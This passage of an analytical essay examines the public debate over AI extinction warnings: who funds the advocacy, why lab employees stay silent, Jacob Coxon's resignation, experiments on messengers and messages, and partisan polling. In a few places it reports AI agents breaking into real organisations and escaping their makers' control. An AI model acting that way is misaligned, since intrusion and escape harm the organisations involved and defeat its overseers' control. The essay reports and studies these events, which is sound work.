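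Even if Tarbell favours worried reporters, it can't explain much of the public's alarm. Most voters already wanted to slow AI down in July 2023, when Tarbell was tiny, and extinction was not among the most common storylines in the coverage that Sanchis studied. The industry's political network, Leading the Future, started with about four times as much money as Tarbell has received in total, though it spends that money on elections.

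The donor charge also fits badly with the capture charge. If Tallinn were funding warnings about AI to enrich Anthropic, he would be unlikely to back ControlAI, which wants to ban the superintelligence that Anthropic is trying to build. The documented facts support a narrower complaint, that a few people with a stake in Anthropic pay for much of the advocacy on AI risk and some of the journalism about it. Neither is therefore fully independent confirmation of the other.

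### Present harms

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers object to the warnings' focus on extinction. In 2023 Bender, a linguist, and the sociologist Alex Hanna urged readers of *Scientific American* to focus on the real harm AI does instead of "end-of-humanity hype". Gebru has said that the people warning about extinction are the same people who poured money into AI companies, and that the warnings divert attention from what those companies do now. The strongest form of the argument is that talking about a future superintelligence lets an executive sound responsible, make his product seem immensely powerful, and avoid questions about biased hiring software or underpaid content moderators.

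Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke this argument into steps. Critics claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, and turns lawmakers' attention to future risks. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for the claim about investment. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the fear. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the group is not neutral, but readers can check its reasoning.

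Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments they ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. Two used only Americans (3,000 and 4,800 people), and one split 3,000 people equally between the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, or how much they would matter.

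The existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. In the largest experiment, every group, including the one that had just read the existential headlines, rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

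In one contrary result, from the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests. The third experiment, which had more participants, found no such drop.

Reading five headlines about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about bias or job losses, but this finding doesn't address much of Gebru's argument. Participants could rate both dangers highly, whereas a Senate committee has limited time for hearings and a foundation has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an academic review, makes this distinction and treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. The experiments also lasted minutes,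 while company heads have been giving these warnings for years.

Talk of extinction doesn't necessarily keep Congress from addressing present harms. The House was preparing to vote on electricity bills just when such talk was more prominent than ever. But that is only one case, and those bills don't help someone whom a faulty facial recognition system has misidentified.

### The safety side's own objection

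Many people on the AI safety side accept most of what Amodei says about the danger but don't want him to speak for them. They think someone who builds the technology cannot credibly ask for its development to stop. If he keeps building it, listeners may conclude that the danger is smaller than he claims.

Opponents of the safety side make the same point. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about AI while building it. According to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*, Sacks told CBS that it made no sense to run a frontier company while believing frontier AI would end humanity, and that Amodei should explain how to make it safe or "step aside".

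Amodei answers that if Anthropic stopped, less careful companies or authoritarian governments would carry on. He argues that by staying in the race, it can show that safety and commercial success go together, so that others compete on safety too. The argument is serious, but every company in a race can use it, and it includes no test for when to stop. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Yoshua Bengio challenged it at the same Security Council meeting, telling governments not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped, because the race "is the product of choices". Amodei promised the council that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary". He would be easier to believe if he said what would make a halt necessary and let outsiders judge whether it had happened.

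Amodei's position as head of Anthropic also limits what he can ask for. He wants slower progress, while PauseAI and Sanders want development to stop. If reporters treat Amodei as the voice of AI safety, their readers may assume his plan is the most cautious one and regard a ban as fringe.

Company heads may be more useful to the safety side as witnesses than as spokespeople, as when Casar cited their comparison of AI to nuclear weapons. Such an admission is persuasive because it seems to go against the speaker's interest, but Sacks and Karpf dispute that it does. Most young Americans also distrust Amodei. Thousands of employees at Amodei's and Altman's companies see the same systems, though many also own shares and their contracts may limit what they can say.

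## Whether informed people are silent by choice or by constraint

People disagree about why those who understand the danger keep quiet, whether it matters who delivers a warning, and whether money or training can produce a good speaker. Most of the evidence on why people keep quiet comes from the staff of frontier labs. They work with the systems every day, and some had long told each other that AI might kill everyone, but few said so in public before September 2026.

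An employee is constrained if she would speak if there were no penalty for it. If she would still say nothing, she has chosen silence, as many in the field did when they thought publicity was harmful. Better laws and contracts would help an employee who fears the penalty, but an employee who thinks silence is wise would speak only if a good argument changed her mind.

### Contracts and shares

In 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise not to disparage the company. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The promise was part of the exit paperwork, so current staff had not signed it and may not have known about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on OpenAI's governance team, refused. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports lab insiders who want to raise concerns, he put about $2 million at risk, or 85% of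 his family's net worth.

OpenAI then told current and former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whatever they had signed, and said it had never done so. But the threat of cancellation could keep people quiet without OpenAI acting on it, because few with most of their savings at stake would have wanted to test it. The company also left open whether it could exclude critics from the private sales where staff can cash in their shares.

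Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, told TIME that broad confidentiality agreements at the leading labs, as well as non-disparagement terms, made it risky to speak. Such agreements can still influence what people say years after they leave. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) writes about a job he left in 2023 and explains that he chose personal moments partly because sharing them kept to the spirit of the agreements he had signed. A former employee bound by such an agreement can still say that AI could kill everyone, but may be unable to give the details that might convince a sceptic.

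The rules have since improved somewhat. SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, and the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act both address concerns that Kokotajlo's case helped to raise, though the AI Whistleblower Initiative says nobody knows whether his case led to them. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a danger or an offence to the authorities. They offer much less protection to a researcher who wants to say on a podcast that the whole industry is reckless. Complaining internally is not always a good substitute. When campaigners called on the big AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, only OpenAI had done so, and some insiders said they did not understand or trust their employer's system.

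Unvested shares give staff a reason to stay, and people who stay have more reason to be careful about what they say. But Vendrov quit Anthropic after about eight months, before any of his shares vested, and NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months* reports that he had not even thought about them. He is hardly typical, though, because employees who care a great deal about their shares are more likely to stay.

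### What lab staff say about speaking out

A dispute on LessWrong in 2025 is one of the better records of why employees hold back. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Ishual and Bagiński (2025) addressed people who had joined labs to make AI safer. They argued that many of these people think the race between labs is unacceptably likely to end in extinction or in humanity losing control of its future, and would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence. In their view, these employees should say so publicly and add that a saner world would not build such systems until it knew how to do so safely.

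Several lab employees replied that they already spoke freely. An OpenAI researcher repeated his view that racing to superintelligence before anyone could make it safe seemed really bad. A colleague supported him for saying so, despite opposing a ban or a pause. An Anthropic employee who worked on making its models more capable called the world's approach "incredibly reckless" and thought a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement. This employee regularly said such things at work and faced little social penalty for it, but did not expect the same at other labs.

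Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, made the fullest case against the essay. Part of his case was that he disagreed with calling for a ban. He thought a ban had no realistic chance politically and did not believe alignment was so hard that every other plan was doomed, so he would not have called for one even if doing so had carried no personal downside.

But Nanda also described penalties for speaking out. As he understood it, a large company lets its staff talk to journalists if it trusts them not to cause an embarrassing headline, and its communications department often wants the right to edit a podcast. Someone who used an interview to call the race insane would probably keep the job but lose permission to give interviews. If they then repeatedly ignored instructions, they might be fired. He worried more that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as troublemakers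 and stop taking their advice. He admitted that listeners to his own podcast interviews might draw some wrong conclusions because they would assume he was saying everything he thought.

Nate Soares, who took part in the discussion, thought this gave up too much. Officials look to the labs for signs of danger, and may conclude that the scientists have things under control if safety researchers sound relaxed. Soares suggested that employees mention in a friendly aside that stopping would be better, then continue the technical conversation. He thought a researcher should probably leave a company that withdrew permission to do that.

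A former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher sided with Soares. He remembered "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, even during a period when he hardly cared whether he left OpenAI. In hindsight, he often could not name anything specific that he had been right to fear, so changing a contract would not have helped him much.

### The Palisade interviews

In September 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Nanda, put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". He described the danger but did not ask for a ban, so he had not changed sides. In 2024 he had also signed a public call for labs to let their staff raise concerns.

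Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said the labs were "racing each other, kind of blindfolded". According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, employees also complained that labs celebrate people who build new models more than those who urge caution. In Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells viewers they should certainly distrust her, because the lab pays her.

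Zvi says such projects include so many former employees because current staff are under pressure not to talk about extinction. He says lab culture discourages it, and some staff also lack permission, especially at Anthropic. The published interviews are consistent with this, since the only interviewee from Anthropic, Jeffrey Ladish, has left the company.

Palisade's interview series is too unusual a sample to settle whether informed people are silent by choice or by constraint. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade approached people through its own contacts and that those who agreed mostly had something they wanted to say. Members of safety teams are over-represented, and Palisade had published only 12 of the 22 interviews it had recorded. At least three of the people quoted in the coverage still worked at a lab.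 Anthropic's absence might be due to a company rule or just to Palisade's limited contacts.

Smartmania also mentions a larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, which collected 1,489 responses in December 2024. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity was 10%, and the mean was 18%. Only about a tenth of the people contacted replied, and those who were worried may have been more likely to do so. Still, Nanda's number looks fairly ordinary among respondents to such a survey, though people rarely give one on camera with their employer named.

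### Funders and attacks

People who work outside the labs depend on funders instead of employers, and a few donors pay for much of the field. There is little evidence that this dependence keeps anyone from talking about extinction. Groups whose funders have ties to effective altruism were among the quickest to spread Jacob Coxon's warning. Donors could more plausibly discourage criticism of Anthropic, in which some of them have invested, or the kind of language John Sherman lost his job for using. Such influence would be hard to detect, because outsiders can't see when a nonprofit drops a sentence from a press release to please a donor.

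Critics of the labs also face legal demands and personal attacks. In 2025 Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages. OpenAI was then in a legal fight with Elon Musk. Calvin kept campaigning and was one of the first people to share Coxon's posts. Coxon also kept giving interviews after AI enthusiasts called his resignation part of a plot. Such attacks may still have silenced other critics, who are harder to notice because they don't give interviews.

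### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon had won two medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, studied mathematics at Cambridge and tried commodity trading before he joined OpenAI in 2023, through a residency for researchers new to AI. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code before anyone teaches it how to behave. A former colleague, who told Hindustan Times that "Jacob is building the brain," remembered him as a normal researcher with the usual concerns. Coxon stayed in pretraining even though a friend had tried to talk him out of it because it might be dangerous for the world.

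Coxon seems to have kept quiet for most of his career because he expected other people to deal with the problem. He did not blame a contract for his silence. He had noticed colleagues, including Kokotajlo, leaving over safety, but assumed that governments would act together to slow AI down if necessary.

In 2026 Coxon moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), he switched from training models to safety research a week before he resigned, but this did not relieve his "feeling of impending doom". On September 8 he posted his resignation from a park bench in San Francisco. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and its shares vest after six months. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by talking up the company's value, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. By the following evening his post had more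 than 115 million views.

Coxon's posts also tried to explain why others stay silent. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces the thread, in which he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press but voice their fears in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the danger, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He urged lab researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions instead of keeping their heads down.

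His colleagues' reactions suggest that he had described them fairly. The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday* quotes an internal message in which one Anthropic employee wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public," and added that this was a good thing. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said publicly within a day that Coxon was right, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

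Coxon says he decided on his own to leave, then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Researchers at nonprofits that had warned about catastrophe for years quickly shared what he wrote. They gave an unknown man an audience, but their help alone can't explain 115 million views, since the same people had promoted many earlier warnings.

Coxon's claims support his view that he is not a whistleblower. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not accuse either company of faking its safety work. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic sacrifice safety to beat a competitor, but that he expected pressure to cut corners. Hundreds of colleagues could have made the same general argument without revealing anything confidential. Confidentiality agreements were therefore probably a smaller obstacle to this kind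 of warning than the wish to keep a job, the fear of looking foolish, or the belief that staying would do more good.

Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director, thinks the fear of looking foolish mattered a great deal. He told the New York Times, in a report republished by The Straits Times, that people had long been "very scared" of seeming too alarmist or extreme. Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch quickly followed Coxon, which supports Leahy's view because their contracts presumably had not changed in the meantime, but someone else had gone first and millions of people had listened. The July break-ins may also have persuaded some of them that the danger was closer, in which case their opinions were new rather than previously withheld.

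### Why earlier resignations drew less notice

Kokotajlo had made much the same accusation two years earlier, in 2024, when he said that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first. His remark appeared in a New York Times report quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. He had risked most of his family's wealth, and he spoke as part of a group. If personal sacrifice were enough to command attention, he should be at least as famous as Coxon.

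Much of the interest in 2024 was in OpenAI's exit agreements, which gave reporters a definite scandal at one company with an obvious remedy. OpenAI provided much of that remedy by promising not to take away departing employees' shares. Coxon accused two companies and had no such simple remedy to offer. By 2026, AI agents had also broken into real organisations, so readers no longer had to imagine a system escaping its makers' control.

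Kokotajlo worked on governance and Saunders on alignment, so people could assume that worrying was part of their job, whereas Coxon had spent his career making models more capable. His last employer had a reputation as the most cautious of the big labs, which Axios said made his departure particularly striking.

Other departures help a little in weighing these explanations. Mrinank Sharma, the safety researcher who warned in February 2026 that the world was in peril, also left Anthropic, so the company's name was not enough to make someone a face of AI safety. He left to pursue poetry, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which may have made his warning easier to treat as a personal story. Joe Benton, who had been on Coxon's Olympiad team, left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon. He went to METR, a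 group that tests AI systems, and only later wrote that humanity might not survive the race. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google after Coxon's departure because he thought AI was already moving too fast and did not want to help make faster chips for it. The public was just as nervous then, and he too worked on the technology itself, but he did not become a face of AI safety, perhaps because a resignation was no longer news.

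People who had left earlier also helped Coxon directly. Kokotajlo, who had set up an organisation that forecasts how AI will develop, shared the thread within minutes. Later that month he testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI alongside the heads of METR and Apollo Research, another testing group. His resignation drew less attention than Coxon's, but it gave him a lasting public role.

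### The rise in salience

David Shor's polling, which Zvi reproduces, is still the best measure of how public opinion changed that month. AI's importance to voters compared with other issues jumped in a single week but remained middling. In the same polling, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80% expected widespread job losses within five to ten years.

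That 64% is no higher than the roughly three in four who told pollsters in July 2023 that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. The questions differed, so this doesn't show that belief fell. But it suggests that the September events mostly made people give more weight to a fear they already had.

The rise cannot be credited to Coxon alone. Reuters, in the report carried by The Jerusalem Post, dates the public's heightened alarm to the Hugging Face break-in in July. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) links the public's attention to both the break-in and the resignation. In the week before Coxon quit, OpenAI told reporters that its latest model amounted to artificial general intelligence, and Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence. In the week after, Amodei called for a slowdown and the Pro-Human Assembly met in Washington.

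The dates of the week in Shor's figures are also uncertain. Zvi reproduces the figures in a post that also covers the Palisade interviews, which came out on September 29, so the jump may have begun well after Coxon's thread. Daily polling between September 8 and Amodei's essay on September 12 would give a better idea of Coxon's own effect, but it would miss any later effect he had by prompting Amodei and others to speak when they did.

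### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from more than 1,100 lab employees, let them speak collectively two months before Coxon resigned. Signing with so many others reduces the risk to each person, because a company can easily withdraw one researcher's permission to talk to journalists but would struggle to do that to hundreds. Senior people at the labs also signed, so the junior employees who joined them were not really defying their superiors.

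In the 2025 dispute on LessWrong, Nanda said he would be shocked if more than 50 lab employees would publicly ask the world to shut down everyone's work, including their own. More than 1,000 employees signed the letter, but they asked only for tools to slow down. This shows that many employees will speak publicly on terms their bosses accept, but not how many would have signed a demand to stop, or whether the rest would have refused out of fear or disagreement.

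After Coxon left, employees began to organise in ways that depend less on their bosses' approval. On September 10, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold a company to its safety commitments. She asked those staying in their jobs to consider how to use their leverage. By early October, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had joined public campaigns to influence policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). Some joked to colleagues that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

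### How to tell choice from constraint

Researchers could test this most directly by asking the same lab employees the same questions twice, once anonymously and once for publication under their names. If 40% privately wanted a halt but only 5% would say so publicly, something would be keeping many of them silent. The researchers would then have to ask those employees what would get them to speak publicly. Someone who would speak if guaranteed against dismissal is constrained, while someone who would still refuse because a halt seems hopeless has made a choice. The AI Whistleblower Initiative may be well placed to run this test, since it has already surveyed frontier lab staff about what stops them from raising concerns, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*.

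Nanda is hard to classify as silent by choice or by constraint, because he disagrees with a ban but also avoids some subjects in interviews to keep his influence at DeepMind. A survey would have to ask separately whether people feel free to describe the danger and whether they feel free to demand a particular policy, since many employees may feel free to give a probability of extinction but not to criticise their employer's plans.

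Another test is whether people speak more freely after the rules change. If OpenAI's exit agreements silenced many people, former employees should have become more critical after the company promised in 2024 not to cancel their shares. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in autumn 2026 allows a similar test, because its staff will be able to turn their holdings into cash. If many of them made blunt statements soon afterwards, that would suggest money had helped keep them quiet. But people who become rich may also leave for other reasons, so researchers would need to compare them with staff at a lab where nothing had changed.

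The labs and interviewers could easily settle the question of permission. A lab could publish its rules on speaking to the press and the number of requests it refuses. Palisade could say how many people it approached at each company, how many declined, and how many said their employer had forbidden it. If most of the Anthropic staff it approached wanted to take part but could not get permission, Zvi would be right about the company. We could infer nothing about Anthropic's rules from the missing interviews if Palisade hardly knew anyone there to ask.

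## Whether it matters who delivers the warning

If more lab employees spoke out, audiences might not find them any more persuasive than other people giving the same warning. Jacob Coxon drew far more notice than Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had a year earlier. This could be a messenger effect, where an audience responds differently because of who is speaking. But the difference may also be due to the break-ins that had happened in the meantime, or to a thread of posts being quicker to read than a book.

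### Separating the speaker from everything else

Campaigners who test their messages also have trouble isolating the effect of the messenger. In July 2026, warnings credited to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei failed to convince conservatives in Engagious's focus groups. In August, Engagious dropped the three names and told the story of the Hugging Face break-in instead. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer struck them as far-fetched. Engagious credits the example and may be right, but removing three unpopular messengers may also have helped, as may dropping the claim that AI makes people dumber. Engagious also did not assign participants to the scripts at random, so the August groups may have been easier to persuade.

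*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) has a similar limitation. It reports a survey of people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, whose median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50% to 70% during the event. These people had chosen to attend, and they were exposed to the speaker, the argument and the discussion together, so the survey can't show how much of the change was due to the speaker.

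A researcher can isolate the speaker's effect by giving every participant the same text and randomly assigning the name on it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and prior worry. If the people who saw Geoffrey Hinton's name then end up more concerned than those who saw Sam Altman's, the name is the only systematic reason. Randomly assigning one of two texts as well lets the researcher compare the speaker's effect with the message's.

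### Experiments on the speaker

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind on 2,142 Americans, though it concerned AI's energy use, not catastrophe. Participants read either that AI saves energy and helps cut emissions, or that its energy use rivals that of whole countries. The text came from either a scientist or a news outlet reporting scientists' findings, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The table shows each group's difference from the control group.

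| | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Positive text | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative text | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The choice of text moved opinion by about 50 points and the choice of speaker by about 2 at most. The speaker made a detectable difference to only one of the many other outcomes, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. With so many comparisons, that could easily be chance. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment on home heating by Hafner and others, which likewise found that the content mattered but the choice among four messengers, who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness, did not.

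These results apply only partly to warnings about extinction. A scientist and a reporter quoting scientists have nearly the same authority, so the experiment did not compare a trusted speaker with a distrusted one. Readers may also rely more on the speaker when the warning is that superintelligence would kill them, because they cannot check that claim, whereas they can form their own view of an electricity bill.

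Health research suggests that the speaker matters more when the choice is between a political ally and an opponent. *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (Pink, Chu and colleagues, 2021) tested endorsements of COVID-19 vaccines on 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans. Those who saw Republican politicians endorse vaccination reported intentions about 7% higher than those who saw Democrats do it. All the politicians recommended the same thing, so the difference is mostly due to who they were. An effect of that size would help a campaign but not transform it, and the study concerned an issue that was already bitterly partisan.

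The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* is closer to the subject but has a weaker design. In a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, voters agreed more with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with one by Marc Andreessen. But the Pope said that AI must be designed for the human good, Hawley called it a threat, and Andreessen said it might be one of the best things people have ever produced, so voters may have been responding to what was said rather than who said it.

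### Whether to open with extinction

Researchers have studied what the speaker should say more than who the speaker should be. In June 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,400 US adults on the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and nearly six in ten agreed with it. The most common reason for disagreeing was that other problems should come first.

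The researchers warned that people may make up such reasons afterwards, without knowing what formed their opinion. A reader suspected that people mainly ask themselves whether "people like me" are concerned, and wanted fewer of the messengers to be nerdy white men. The researchers replied that an experiment could test this fairly easily, but they doubted the theory because women were already more supportive of a pause than men. That is weak evidence against the theory, since women might be even more supportive if they heard the case from a woman.

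*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction have not produced a mass movement. People avoid reminders of death and tend to respond to them by defending the worldview they already hold. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may therefore catch their attention but lead them to dismiss the warning. People also underestimate exponential growth, even when they know about this bias, so a forecast of AI that rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. And they engage poorly with anything they can't relate to their own lives. Because nobody has lived through an AI takeover, it is harder to relate to than a lonely child confiding in a chatbot, which any parent can imagine.

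Nuclear war looks like a counterexample, since the 1983 television film *The Day After* did affect public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the second world war. If that explains the film's effect, the break-ins of 2026 should have made warnings about AI easier to take in, because they gave people a real event to think of. The August focus groups reacted roughly that way.

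The same paper reports a test in which 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages on six themes in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children did well whatever the wording, and existential risk came last. It did slightly better among people aged 18–24, who placed it fourth of the six. This method ranks messages against each other but can't show whether the top message would make anyone act, or whether the bottom one puts people off. It also doesn't test the three psychological explanations, because participants could have disliked the existential messages for other reasons. The paper comes largely from people in advocacy, though its results give little support to the approach their own side usually takes.

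Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, has since run a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, and then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental arguments did best of the 11 tested and extinction did worst, according to the Lab's account in Waging Nonviolence, *The data center fight is going global* (2026). On the Lab's index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. Anger was more closely associated with action than fear was. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence of willingness to act than a stated preference.

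The environmental result suits at least one of the Lab's donors. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Lab's application on Manifund for money to do this research, lists the Climate Emergency Fund as a donor. That fund has given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI, Waging Nonviolence reports. The Lab registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to bias a trial towards a welcome result.

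Jobs ranked first in the American test but only in the middle of the British one. The countries and methods differed, but people may also worry about losing their jobs without seeing that as a reason to protest. Participants in the American focus groups often thought it was up to them to retrain.

In 2026 a technology entrepreneur who was new to the field used these results to argue that campaigners should not open with extinction. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London that February, drew about 300 people, while in the same period more than 1,800 people in a small Pennsylvania town signed a petition and stopped a data centre. The entrepreneur would start with harms that people can see, let experts write the rules, and expect the rules to widen later. The model for this approach is Britain's Online Safety Act, which followed the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful posts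 on Instagram. The act has since grown to cover AI chatbots.

That is a fair precedent for a law that expands in scope, but regulating a chatbot's conversations with children is still far from controlling how a company trains its next model. The entrepreneur also made an exception for lobbying, because ControlAI had won over more than a hundred parliamentarians by talking about extinction, so the advice applies more to mass campaigns than to private briefings. The comparisons were between arguments, not speakers, so a warning of extinction may do badly as a line in a survey but better when it comes from a Nobel laureate or the reader's own priest.

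### Whether radicals help moderates

A speaker can also change how audiences judge everyone else on the same side. Extreme members may make the moderates look reasonable, or they may make the whole cause look irrational. This is known as the radical flank effect, and Leicht did not expect it to help AI safety.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. In each experiment, all participants read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of another group whose demands and tactics varied. Support for the moderates rose when the other group used radical tactics such as property destruction or violence. The moderates seemed less radical by contrast, so participants identified with them more. Radical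 demands did not have this effect. If that holds for AI, Yudkowsky's call for a total halt does little to increase support for people who only want safety tests, because he makes this radical demand through books and interviews, which are not radical tactics.

The best-known field study concerns Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked London's M25 motorway in November 2022. In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after the protests. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much milder group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The protests may not explain the whole increase, because the study had no comparison group that the protests could not have reached,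 and a UN climate summit took place the same month.

Disruption can also make people less willing to identify with a cause. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a randomised trial in which some participants read an article about disruptive British protests. The share who named the environment as a top problem rose by 13% (from 13%), and support for environmental policies rose by 3% (from 47%). But the share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5% (from 54%). These seem to be relative changes, in which case each amounts to fewer than three people in a hundred. Concern about climate change did not change measurably.

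### The threat to OpenAI and the attack on Altman's home

OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices on November 21, 2025, because it believed someone from Stop AI might want to hurt its staff. Stop AI, which had already expelled Sam Kirchner, said it had told the police it feared for the safety of AI developers. When members then found his home unlocked and empty, the group alerted security staff at the big AI companies, although it knew of no specific threat.

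Stop AI distanced itself from Kirchner again after the attack on Sam Altman's home the following April. This fits the flank research, since moderates gain only if audiences can tell them apart from the radicals. But many outsiders couldn't tell PauseAI from Stop AI. Also, a group can expel only its own members, and Yudkowsky and Soares can't control who reads their book.

The motorway protests were nonviolent, and the online experiments only described violence, so real violence may have quite different effects. Omar Wasow (2020) estimated in *Agenda Seeding* that violent protests in 1968 moved white American voters towards the Republicans by 1.5–7.9%, enough to decide that year's presidential election. But those were large disturbances in many cities, which also differ from one missing man and one firebomb. Two months after the attack on Altman's home, Verasight still found overwhelming support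 for making companies publish their safety tests. Nobody knows what the support would have been without the attack, though, and a death could have changed it a great deal.

### Whether AI risk has become a party issue

The choice of messenger matters more if people take their view of AI from their party, and in June 2025 they mostly did not. Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, including independents who leaned towards each party, were more concerned than excited about AI. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. That July, the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) still described AI as "not a polarized issue".

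The parties differed much more on questions about danger that autumn. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from September 18–21. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

| Opinion | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
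|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center, June 2025) | 51% | – | 50% |
| AI risks are very serious (YouGov, September 2026) | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| AI is bad for society (The Pulse of NH, October 2026) | 63% | 58% | 47% |
| High risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH, October 2026) | 40% | 34% | 24% |

The questions differ, so the table can't show how far opinion moved. The parties had begun to diverge, at least about the companies, before Donald Trump was calling the backlash against AI a Democratic hoax that September. According to Axios, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by May 2026. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, disputes Trump's claim by pointing out that 47% of Republicans opposed data centres in that week's polling.

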